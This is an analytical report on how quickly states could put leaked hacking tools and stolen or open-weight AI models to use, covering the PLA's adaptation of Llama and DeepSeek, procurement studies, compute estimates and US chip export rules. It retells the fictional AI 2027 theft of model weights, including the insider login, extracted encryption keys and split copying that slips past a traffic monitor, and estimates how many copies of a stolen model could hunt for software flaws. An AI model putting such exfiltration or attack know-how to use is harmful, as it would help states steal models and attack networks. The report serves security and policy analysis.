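Buckeye was missing a way to learn how the target's memory was arranged. The NSA's tools had their own methods for this, but Buckeye used a different Windows flaw, which Microsoft did not know about until Symantec reported it in September 2018.

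Symantec considers two other explanations, a poorly secured NSA server and a rogue insider, but finds less technical support for them. In its public statement, reprinted in Scoop's *Buckeye group used Equation Group tools pre-Shadow Brokers*, Symantec was more confident, calling this the first case it had seen of a group recovering unknown tools used against it and then using them to attack others. CERT-EU (2019), the security team of the EU institutions, said only that the origin was unknown.

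The evidence of copying is stronger in a second case. In *The Story of Jian*, Itkin and Cohen (2021) studied a tool that a Chinese group called APT31 had used to take full control of Windows computers it had already entered. The tool collected a long description of the victim's version of Windows but used only three items from it, which is odd for a simple tool but makes sense if the code came from a larger toolkit. When they searched for other programs containing the tool's table of settings, they found the leaked NSA files.

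Two researchers at the security company Check Point concluded that APT31 had obtained the program itself, in two versions, and not just a recording of network traffic. The company's summary, *Jian*, suggests that the group could have captured it during an NSA operation against a Chinese target, on a third party's network that both sides were watching, or by attacking the NSA's infrastructure. In the first two cases, the NSA would have exposed the tool by using it, because a program of this kind has to run on the victim's computer, where an alert victim can keep a copy.

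The NSA's version dates from 2013 at the latest, and APT31 had built the core of its copy by October 2014. Nobody outside the group knows when it got the original, so the copying could have taken a week or a year. A secretly captured tool can stay useful for years. APT31 used Jian from at least 2015 until March 2017, when Microsoft repaired the flaw after a report from the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin. Buckeye had almost a year before Microsoft repaired the first of the two flaws it exploited, and the second stayed open until March 2019. By the time the Shadow Brokers released their tools, Microsoft had already started repairing the flaws those tools relied on.

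### Why the attacks came within weeks

The leaked tools were tiny compared with model weights. Itkin and Cohen point out that moving a stolen cyber weapon to another continent can be as simple as sending an email. An ordinary computer could run the tools, and the Shadow Brokers had published finished exploits, not just descriptions of flaws.

WannaCry's makers also needed few computers of their own, because the infected machines did the work of spreading it. Each one looked for vulnerable machines on its own network and at random internet addresses. If the number of infected machines had doubled every hour, one would have become more than 130,000 in 17 hours.

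Many computers also remained vulnerable. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) said the company had already repaired most of the flaws. This was correct, but it didn't help customers who had not installed the repairs. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft released the repair for the flaw it used. Microsoft had not at first offered that repair for older systems such as Windows XP. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon official, told the Washington Post that the NSA and Microsoft had handled the repair properly but that no senior official had told the public how serious the flaw was. NotPetya did enormous damage even after WannaCry had made that obvious, though it could also spread with stolen passwords.

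EternalBlue's 28 days is not a reliable guide to other leaked hacking tools. People remember EternalBlue because hackers used it quickly and did great damage with it. The Shadow Brokers published many other tools that never became famous, some of which no longer worked on any version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

### Would a leaked model be used as quickly?

If someone published the weights of a closed model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, a 2.8-terabyte file would take about six hours to download at one gigabit per second. The maker's limits on how fast data can leave its network would no longer delay anyone.

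A state could not capture such a model by being attacked with it, though, because the model would stay on the attacker's servers. The victim could record only the commands and exploits the model produced. Those might be valuable, and the victim could reuse them, as Buckeye apparently did, but they would not give it the model's ability to write new ones. The victim might recover the whole model file if the model were small enough to run on the equipment sent against it, such as a drone.

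Unlike EternalBlue, a leaked model needs more than an ordinary computer to run. A state that already runs large open-weight models would have the chips and engineers, and could probably get a leaked one working in days or weeks. A poorer state might struggle. North Korea, which allegedly staged the first big attack with EternalBlue, could be among the slower users of a leaked model.

A hacking unit could adapt a leaked AI model quickly, much as WannaCry's makers, who already had their ransomware, only had to add a better way to spread it in 2017. The unit could swap the leaked model into software it had already built around a downloadable one. Other people would probably publish versions that no longer refused harmful requests, much as RiskSense published reusable code. The unit could then use the model against one weakly defended target and accept failures. An army's planning staff can't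 work that way, so the 2017 dates don't show how long the staff would need.

AI models differ most from the leaked tools in what they need to run at scale. WannaCry spread using its victims' computers, whereas every running copy of a model needs chips that its operator controls. This limits attacks in which the model has to make decisions throughout, such as working its way through a company's network. It matters much less if the model writes one exploit and the hackers put it into a program that spreads by itself, because they could then switch the model off.

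A leaked model would also lose its value differently from a leaked hacking tool. EternalBlue depended on one flaw and stopped working on any computer whose owner installed the patch, though it stayed in use for years. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, quotes a New York Times report that Chinese state hackers took it up after the North Koreans and Russians. No single patch would make a leaked model useless, because it could look for another flaw. It would become less valuable only as software improved and newer models overtook it.

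Unlike in 2017, defenders could use the same model to repair software, as the Project Glasswing partners did. The NSA could tell Microsoft exactly what to fix, whereas the maker of a stolen model could not list every flaw the model might find. But the maker could run its own copy on the most important software and start repairing the flaws it found before the thief's first attack. Those repairs would still have to reach people's computers, and in 2017 a month's head start with a finished repair was not enough.

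## From downloadable models to Chinese military use

A state doesn't have to steal an open-weight model, so the time it takes to put the model to use starts on the day the developer publishes the weights. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has been working with Meta's Llama and, more recently, with DeepSeek's models. Public records show fairly well how long it took to adapt these models, but show much less about when soldiers began using the results.

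### Llama and ChatBIT

Meta's researchers published their paper on Llama on 27 February 2023. Sixteen months later, in June 2024, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a version of Llama for military intelligence work, in a paper. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the other four at universities in Beijing.

The interval depends on which Llama the researchers used. The Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) names Llama 2 but gives its release date as February 2023. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, which would shorten the interval to 11 months. The abstract of the researchers' paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), names LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of the first Llama, so the interval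 is probably 16 months.

The first Llama was also the Meta model that RAND counted as a leak. Meta had offered it only to researchers it approved, but about a week later someone posted the files online. Nobody has said publicly how the ChatBIT team got its copy, so this first example of open-weight adaptation may have started with a leaked file.

Zhang and colleagues wanted a model that could answer military questions without making things up, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records from the internet and trained Llama further on them. They probably used low-rank adaptation, a method that needs little computing power, which Cheung (2024) explains with reference to their paper in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. The method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A typical table of weights in Llama-13B has 5,120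 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. The addition can be the product of two thin tables, one with 5,120 rows and 8 columns and the other with 8 rows and 5,120 columns. Together they hold about 82,000 numbers, 0.3 per cent as many, so a university laboratory can afford to train them.

In the team's tests, ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on four measures than Vicuna-13B, another model based on Llama. All four count how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, which is a poor test of accuracy. If the reference is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres", an answer that gives 3,000 kilometres still matches seven of the eight words. Press reports added that ChatBIT beat models about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. That figure is a claim about Vicuna's general performance and does not measure how ChatBIT compares with GPT-4 on military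 questions.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Pomfret and Pang that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. But models learn language and general knowledge from those tokens, and ChatBIT inherited both from Llama. Adapting a finished model takes far less data. The Shanghai researchers who distilled OpenAI's o1 used only 10,750 examples. A better objection is that the records came from the open internet, so an analyst could have looked up anything ChatBIT learned from them.

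ChatBIT was therefore a working prototype by June 2024. No public source confirms that a unit bought, tested or deployed it. According to Cheung, its developers argued that it was ready to answer questions and support operations, but listed planning, training simulations and command decisions only as future uses.

Two other Llama projects took about as long to be published. In August 2024, 13 months after Meta released Llama 2, researchers at the state arms maker Norinco described using it to control simulated troops in exercises. In October, researchers at the state aircraft maker AVIC presented a system for jamming enemy radar, in which Llama 2 chose the general strategy and a faster program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. The system raised the score in a simulation by about 25 to 31 per cent. Neither paper is evidence that such a system has been deployed.

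Meta called any use of its models by the PLA unauthorised and contrary to its terms, which forbid military applications. It can do little to enforce those terms once a model file is public. According to Fortune, the company also called a single, outdated version of Llama "irrelevant" when China was investing more than $1 trillion to overtake the United States. The point about age is fair, but working with an old model can still give an army practice in adapting a newer one. China's Defence Ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not reply to Reuters.

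### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month. According to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), users liked the models because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes. The PLA also had a political reason to prefer a Chinese model, since Beijing wants to depend less on Western technology.

The first military product appeared within weeks. In February 2025 Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, and Reuters reported that DeepSeek powered it. Designing a military vehicle takes longer than a month, so Norinco presumably added the model to one it already had. The model's role in the vehicle is not public.

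Purchase requests soon followed. McFaul and Bresnick describe several in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. Both work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which has collected thousands of PLA procurement documents.

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack".
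- In May a research laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which American export controls cover, to study radar and infrared signatures with DeepSeek-70B and an Alibaba model.
- In August a unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, summarise, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images.
- Other requests, for which they give no date, concern the control of groups of unmanned vehicles and propaganda for "psychological attack".

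DeepSeek-70B is probably the 70-billion-parameter Llama model into which DeepSeek distilled R1. If so, a PLA laboratory was still using Meta's weights after the military had supposedly moved on to Chinese models.

By October 2025, some of this had gone beyond requests. Cheung and Lau (2025) report in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* that companies had won contracts to build DeepSeek tools for the PLA and that some pilots were under way, but they don't identify the units or give results. The clearest account of use comes from engineers rather than a unit in the field. By early May, a senior engineer at a fighter jet design institute had said that his team was using DeepSeek in its research.

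The table counts months from the release of the first Llama and of R1.

| Stage | Llama and ChatBIT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released | February 2023 | January 2025 |
| Prototype | By June 2024 (month 16) | Norinco vehicle, February 2025 (month 1) |
| Paper | June 2024 (month 16) | By June 2025 (month 5) |
| Purchase | No public evidence | First dated request March 2025 (month 2), contracts awarded by October (month 9) |
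| Trial | No public evidence | Under way by October 2025 (month 9) |
| Service in a combat unit | No public evidence | No public confirmation |

The PLA moved through the early stages much faster with DeepSeek's models. By 2025 its researchers and suppliers had spent two years learning to adapt language models, and DeepSeek's models worked well in Chinese from the start. Some of the apparent speed comes from comparing different kinds of papers, because the ChatBIT paper reported a finished experiment, while several DeepSeek papers discuss what the models might do one day.

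### What the procurement studies counted

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and a language model, and checked a sample by hand. The 2,090 notices that stated a value came to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. This is a tiny part of China's military budget, which is several hundred billion dollars a year.

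The notices went to 1,560 organisations. McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that had won at least two contracts, and found that nearly three-quarters were companies that did not report any state ownership. State companies and defence research institutes still took 11 of the top 15 places. Between May and December the number of awards rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent. (They print 16 per cent, which doesn't match their own counts.)

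*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied more than 9,000 requests from the same two years, rather than the awards. In many of them, the PLA sought delivery within three to six months of signing the contract. Most of the budgets were small and none of the requests was for a major weapons system, so the PLA was probably buying prototypes to find out what worked. Dividing the number of awards by the number of requests would not give a success rate, because the award data has gaps, including most of the first four months of 2023.

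Of the three studies, only the third, by Cheung and Lau, concentrates on DeepSeek. Cheung examined several hundred tenders that the PLA published over six months in 2025, and dozens of them named DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day. If "dozens" means 60, DeepSeek appeared in about one notice in 75,000. In its own search, Reuters saw a dozen tenders from that year that involved DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

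None of the three studies includes classified purchases, so they could easily miss the most advanced projects. They also can't show what happened after delivery. Probasco and colleagues say the requests don't show whether the PLA got workable systems or adopted them. McFaul and Bresnick nevertheless write that the Chinese military is "actively adopting" commercial language models. Their documents are better evidence that it is trying to buy these models than that it is adopting them, and the paper concedes near the end that it can't make comprehensive claims about adoption.

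### Why adoption might be quick

People who expect China to move quickly point to its laws and policies. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges every organisation and citizen to help the intelligence services. He also cites military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of removing the barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces. In his view, no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse a request from the Communist Party.

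Any legal pressure on DeepSeek matters less for downloadable models than it seems to, because the PLA can download R1 whether or not the company agrees, just as it could download Llama. Legal pressure would be useful for getting a model the company had kept private, or for borrowing its engineers. A State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. DeepSeek, Norinco and China's defence ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions about military use.

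The purchasing records are better evidence of speed than the laws are. One unit asked for a DeepSeek system two months after R1's release, and the PLA often wants delivery within six months, so it is clearly in a hurry. Cheung and Lau also found support at influential institutions, including a leading aircraft design institute, and among researchers linked to the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The PLA has an unusual motive for wanting machines that help with decisions, because it doubts its own officers' judgment.

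### Why papers and tenders may overstate it

That motive could also slow adoption. An army that distrusts its officers may hesitate to let them act on advice from a machine that neither they nor their superiors can check. Chinese defence leaders have publicly promised to keep humans in control of weapons, and a retired deputy head of the Academy of Military Science called in 2024 for United Nations limits on military AI. These statements aren't binding, but a cautious commander could cite them.

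Chinese specialists have their own doubts. CSET reviewed 59 journal articles that PLA officers, defence engineers and academics published between 2020 and 2022, and found that many of the writers worried about being behind the American military in fielding AI. Those articles predate Llama and DeepSeek, and the newer complaints are more specific. According to Cheung, researchers found that Llama had too little knowledge of military strategy and too little Chinese in its training data. Cheung and Lau cite evaluations in which DeepSeek's response times varied, its results were hard to reproduce on a poor network, and the tests were too small to be convincing. One military academy warned of overly aggressive target selection.

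Some of the published claims also look doubtful. The same academy reportedly considered R1 too large for small drones and V3 more compact. But DeepSeek built R1 from V3, and both have 671 billion parameters, so whoever made the comparison had probably not tried to install both models. At one byte per parameter, each model takes up 671 gigabytes, which is too much for any small drone to run. Only the much smaller distilled versions could fit.

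In May 2025, researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. The comparison is also odd, because it gives the planners only about 17 seconds per scenario. No staff plans an operation that way, so the claimed 3,600-fold gain in speed doesn't measure a practical benefit to a commander.

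Authors and suppliers have good reasons to mention DeepSeek, which was the most famous Chinese model of 2025 and politically safe to praise. A supplier can meet a tender's requirement by connecting an existing product to the model, even if nobody ever uses the connection. Patents are even weaker evidence of military use, because applicants don't need to own the equipment they describe. Beihang University, for example, applied for one on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms deal with other drones and light aircraft.

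The sceptical reading is more plausible for combat uses, and the optimistic one for other uses. A wrong translation does little harm if an analyst checks it, so a unit can start using a translation system soon after delivery. Hackers on a practice network can also tolerate failures. A system that assigns targets needs testing of a kind that no public record describes. People disagree partly because they have different uses in mind when they say that the PLA has "adopted" DeepSeek.

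### An American yardstick

By official dates, the US military took longer than nine months to begin a chatbot trial after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The US Air Force announced NIPRGPT, a chatbot for its unclassified network that it described as an experiment, in June 2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. General availability took 36 months. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which offered Google's Gemini to about three million military and civilian staff. Both were tools for office work, so they are weak evidence of how long a combat system would take.

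Starting the comparison at R1's release in January 2025 makes China look faster than it was, because people already knew by then what chatbots were for. The Chinese pilot projects of October 2025 came 35 months after the release of ChatGPT. Earlier projects may have gone unreported, but there is no sign in these records that China was much faster overall.

In America, too, adding a second model was much faster than adding the first. In February 2026, two months after GenAI.mil opened, OpenAI announced that it was adding ChatGPT. By then the Pentagon had built the accounts, networks and rules.

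### How long the two steps take

Judging by the records, the adapt step takes roughly six to 16 months. The lower figure assumes that a unit publishes its request two months after a model's release, signs a contract a month later and gets delivery three months after that. If signing takes two months and delivery six, the total is ten months, which is consistent with pilots being under way by month nine. The upper figure comes from ChatBIT and is somewhat too high because it includes the time taken to write and publish the paper. Engineers who only want help at their desks need much less time, as the aircraft designers showed within four months.

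The records don't show whether or when the systems entered service, which could have happened in secret soon after the first deliveries. For ordinary staff work, a reasonable guess is one to two years after a working prototype, based on the closest available comparison, the 18 months between the Air Force's experiment and GenAI.mil. There is no basis for an estimate for command or targeting. The hypothetical army planning staff in the first section needed six months to adapt a model and 24 to put it into service. Six months now looks a little quick, and 24 is still plausible but unconfirmed.

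These figures apply to an army building a system around a language model for the first time. The Anhui unit asked for a practice network that would work with DeepSeek "and other large models", so it may already have prepared for the quick swap to a stolen model described in the first section. The unit would still need enough chips to run the new model, and PLA buyers have struggled for years to get enough. Between 2019 and 2025 they requested particular chips 540 times, according to a study reported by The Wire China, and nearly half the requests were for Nvidia chips that the United States does not allow China to buy.

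## Running a stolen model at scale

Chinese military buyers already struggle to get enough chips for models that anyone can download. They would need the same kinds of chips to run a stolen model, and a state that wanted to run thousands of copies at once would need many. The best-known account of such a theft is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario about an American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It presents the best guess of five people, one of them a former OpenAI researcher, who drew on existing trends, about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

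### The theft of Agent-2

In January 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is almost as good at research engineering as the best human experts. With its help, the company improves its methods three times as fast as it would without AI. OpenBrain keeps the model to itself, but Chinese spies inside the company know about it, and in February China's leaders order its theft.

The attackers use an insider's administrator login to get into about 25 servers. The insider may be a spy, a victim of blackmail or unaware. The attackers extract encryption keys from the servers' confidential computing system, wait for a routine update of the model and copy about 4 per cent of the 3-terabyte file from each server. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. Another AI model that monitors the traffic flags an odd transfer, but too late to stop the theft.

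The story's numbers are fairly plausible. The data centre can send out roughly 100 gigabytes a second, and each server just under one. If all 25 servers sent at that rate at once, they would use up to a quarter of the capacity, which would be hard to miss. Sending the whole file over two hours requires only about 0.4 gigabytes a second. But the plan works only because OpenBrain has no tight egress limit. At the 300 gigabytes a day in the earlier example, the same theft would take ten days.

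Dean (2025), a co-author, explains OpenBrain's weak security in a supplement, *Security Forecast*. Dean assumed that about 1,000 employees of a leading American company could work with its weights in late 2024, and that companies would see little reason to restrict that access before 2026. Dean expected companies to reach SL3 in 2026 and to need about 12 more months to reach SL5, even with top-priority help from the government. A theft in early 2027 falls within that period. In anonymous polls at AI security workshops, security specialists broadly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, though people who attend such workshops probably worry about theft more than most.

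AI 2027 describes a scenario in which DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain before the theft. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, from smuggled chips, older chips bought legally and domestic chips about three years behind. By February the government has gathered 40 per cent of China's computing power at one nuclear power plant, cut off from outside networks, and retaliatory American cyberattacks do little damage there. DeepCent hurries to get the stolen model, Agent-2, running efficiently to speed up its own research.

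The threefold speed-up is for OpenBrain. DeepCent would presumably gain less, because it has fewer chips for running copies and testing their ideas. The speed-up also applies only to improvements in methods. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to better methods and the other half to more computing power. If methods improve three times as fast and computing power grows as before, overall progress is only about twice as fast.

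The authors have since qualified their dates. In July 2025 they made their median forecast for an AI that outdoes the best human programmers a year and a half later. In November they stressed that 2027 was their most likely year for human-level AI when they published, but that their median forecasts were somewhat later. The theft would presumably come later too, since China steals Agent-2 for its skill at research. The assumed six-month lag has held up better, at least for hacking, where AISI measured a lag of four to seven months.

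### What would still separate the two countries

DeepSeek's releases had persuaded many people that China was catching up. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that this mattered less than it seemed if powerful AI came soon, because China would probably steal the American models anyway. He expected the United States to do the same if Chinese companies were ahead and kept their models private.

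Greenblatt expects security to improve too slowly to keep important models from rival states. A model that speeds up the work of AI researchers tenfold will have about SL3 security at best, so a state could easily steal it. A model that outperforms the top human experts might have SL4, and a state would probably still get it. Only models far beyond human ability would be safe, partly because AI would have helped to secure them. Two rival states would therefore have the same important models, but would differ in how much compute they have, how quickly they can adapt a model and how well they use it. Greenblatt ranks compute first because AI can speed up work on the other two.

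The argument assumes that the thefts succeed. No such theft by a state is publicly known, and a company might delay one long enough to make it pointless. Greenblatt still wants better security, especially before AI becomes far more capable than people. The argument is therefore a plan for what happens if security fails, and it is useful even to someone who puts the chance of failure at only one in three.

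A theft also gives two states the same model only for a short time, because the victim keeps improving its own. OpenBrain updates Agent-2 every day, and in March, a month after the theft, it has Agent-3, which speeds up its research fourfold. Suppose the theft puts DeepCent level with OpenBrain and the stolen model doubles the speed of DeepCent's research. Every month, OpenBrain does four months of ordinary research and DeepCent does two. After three months, DeepCent is again six months of ordinary research behind, as it was before the theft. The doubling is an invented figure, but any thief who works more slowly than the victim will fall behind again.

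How much a stolen model's ageing matters depends on how it is used. A model that is the best in the world at finding software flaws can do great damage in its first three months, and it doesn't get worse at finding them when a better model appears. The main problem for the thief is that defenders with newer models may repair the flaws first. Ageing would do more harm to a research programme, which needs a lasting advantage and might have to steal again to keep it.

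Greenblatt's claim that AI can speed up its own adaptation is persuasive for technical work. A stolen model could help rewrite its own software for Chinese chips, produce training examples and test the result. In the invented table in the first section, the hackers needed three months from theft to first use and the army planning staff needed 31 months. If the model halved the time needed to get it running and adapt it, the hackers would need two months and the planners 27.5. Most of the planners' time goes to testing, approval and training, which depend on how quickly commanders come to trust the system. For several years, rival armies could therefore differ more in how much they use AI than in how much compute they have.

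Compute is the largest of the three differences that Greenblatt lists, but weapons, which aren't on the list, matter as well. One reader asked Greenblatt who would win a fight between two states with the same highly advanced AI if one had ten times the compute and the other had five times the drones, and nobody can answer that in general.

### How many copies could China run?

A running copy here means one stream of work, such as one agent trying to break into one network. The first section simplified matters by giving every copy sixteen chips of its own. In practice, a group of chips that holds the weights once can produce text for many copies at the same time, so the number running at once is:

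copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies, led by Google, owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so the five companies owned about 14 million and Chinese companies about 1 million.

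The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then, most likely around 660,000. Adding the chips that Chinese companies own legally gives a total of 1.3 to 2.6 million in the country.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk estimate started from the work Chinese companies do with AI and reached almost the same number, though its author admits that both could be wrong in ways that cancel out. So China has roughly 5 per cent of the world total by legal ownership and 14 per cent by access. The 12 per cent in *AI 2027* falls between them. *Compute Forecast*, a later projection that also covers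 Europe, assumes 11 per cent for China, citing an Epoch AI estimate of 11.5 per cent that measures the electricity the chips use instead of the work they do.

Estimates of how widely a state could run a stolen model should exclude rented chips, because putting the weights on someone else's servers would risk exposing the theft. Renting still helps indirectly, because a company that trains its own models on rented chips in Malaysia leaves more chips at home free to run the stolen one.

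In 2025, Huawei engineers reported that one of the company's AI chips, running DeepSeek's R1, produced a total of 1,943 tokens a second when each user got about 20 a second, but only 538 when each user got about 67. One chip could therefore run about 97 copies at the slower speed or eight at the faster speed.

The high case in the table uses the slow copies and assumes that the stolen model takes no more work per token than R1. The low case uses the fast copies and assumes that the model takes ten times as much. In the high case, the state devotes 40 per cent of its chips to the model, the share that the Chinese government has gathered in one place in the scenario. In the low case it devotes 5 per cent, which is an invented figure. For simplicity, a Huawei chip counts as one H100-equivalent, although it is somewhat weaker.

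| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China (H100-equivalents) | 1.3 million | 2.6 million |
| Chips for the stolen model | 65,000 | 1.04 million |
| Tokens per second per chip | 54 | 1,943 |
| Tokens per second per copy | 67 | 20 |
| Copies at once in China | 52,000 | 101 million |
| Copies at once on the same share of the five American companies' chips | 564,000 | 544 million |

The two Chinese results differ by a factor of almost 2,000. Only a factor of 16 comes from the number of chips, and the rest from the model and how fast each copy has to work. Both results are somewhat generous, because the chips also have to process the input to each copy, and an agent that works for hours uses more and more memory.

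The ratio between the countries varies much less. If both used the same share of their chips to run the same model, the five American companies could run about 11 times as many copies as China in the low case and five times as many in the high case.

### Where chips are a real limit

Whether 52,000 copies are enough depends on the job. In the table below, 200,000 is the number of Agent-3 copies that OpenBrain runs in the scenario. The other figures for copies needed are invented.

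| Use | Copies needed | Share of China's low-case capacity | Share of its high-case capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking for flaws in one important program | 100 | 0.2% | Almost nothing |
| Attacking 1,000 networks at once, with ten copies each | 10,000 | 19% | 0.01% |
| Automating AI research | 200,000 | 385% | 0.2% |
| Giving each of 100 million office workers an assistant | 100 million | 1,900 times too much | 99% |

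A shortage of chips gives little protection against the uses of a stolen model that people fear most, such as searching for flaws and designing weapons. The 2.8-terabyte model from the earlier example would fit into the memory of 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. Even in the low case, running 100 copies to search for flaws takes the computing power of only 124 chips, which a well-funded criminal group could afford. Designing a weapon also takes few chips, because a few hundred copies can produce more ideas than laboratories can build and test.

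Uses that need only thousands of copies may be the first to matter. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, by a contributor to the *AI 2027* scenario, predicts that hacking will be among the first AI skills to affect relations between states. In the scenario, American officials value the model Agent-2 because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses in parallel, and China could run thousands of copies even on the low estimate. The argument that compute decides who benefits from a stolen model is therefore weakest in the early years.

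A lead in chips matters more when both sides compete at the same job, because the outcome depends on the ratio of their chips. Designing one weapon only requires having enough. If China uses a stolen model to look for flaws in American software and American companies run five to eleven times as many copies of it to repair them, the defenders have a good chance of finding most of the flaws first, though they still have to get the repairs onto people's computers.

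The same difference applies to efficiency gains, which gradually remove the limit on any job of a fixed size but don't help a state that is trying to out-compute its rival. If the compute needed to run models halved every eight months, the rate RAND gives for training, China's low-case stock could support 200,000 copies after about 16 months without any new chips. American companies would benefit equally, so the ratio between the two would not change.

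Extra copies of a model bring diminishing returns in research. OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at thirty times their speed, yet its methods improve only four times as fast as they would without AI. This is partly because ideas have to be tested, and experiments also need chips. A state with a stolen research model and few chips would produce ideas much faster than it could test them.

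Ordinary economic use needs by far the most copies, but a thief might attempt it anyway. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another story on AI Futures Project's blog, DeepCent adapts the stolen Agent-2 for release under the name Deep-1. Customers would then compete with hackers and researchers for the same chips, and OpenBrain might recognise its model.

### The H200 and China's own restrictions

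Greenblatt argues that if stolen models are the main danger, export controls have to cover the chips that run models as well as those suited to large training runs. But in January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened its policy on selling chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. It had normally refused licences but began to decide case by case, as BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out. The H200 performs about as many calculations per second as the H100 but has more and faster memory, which makes it particularly good at running models.

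According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the rule capped shipments to China at half the number that went to American customers, required an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, and imposed a 25 per cent tariff. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the rule could allow up to a million chips, with about four times as much computing power as China could make for itself that year. It expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China in 2026 if there were no exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much if H200 sales were unrestricted.

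Few of the chips reached China. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then Beijing was the main obstacle. When it approved the first deliveries in August, each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

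In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were sitting in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Beijing does not want to depend on American technology, and it reportedly wanted companies to train models on the H200s they received and use Chinese chips for inference. Unofficial sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

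On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth of them and related products there in three months. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. But if Beijing let in the Hong Kong stockpile, the computing power inside China would grow by between 23 and 46 per cent from its level at the end of 2025. Beijing might quickly drop its objections to American hardware if it had just stolen a powerful model.

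Weaker chips are a less visible gap, and one that follows from Greenblatt's argument. CNA also mentions orders by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for more than 3 million Nvidia graphics cards that fall below the export limits. If each card did a fifth of an H100's work, together they would add as much computing power as the Hong Kong stockpile. These cards are poorly suited to training a leading model, which needs thousands of chips to work closely together. They are much more useful for inference, as long as a large model's weights can be split across enough of them.

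### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. The American government previously held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 changed this.

A US rule now requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Data centres already providing that power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception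 for American companies that report their shipments. It also covers remote computing used to train or supply models for Chinese firms, so they can't avoid it by having someone else do the training (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026).

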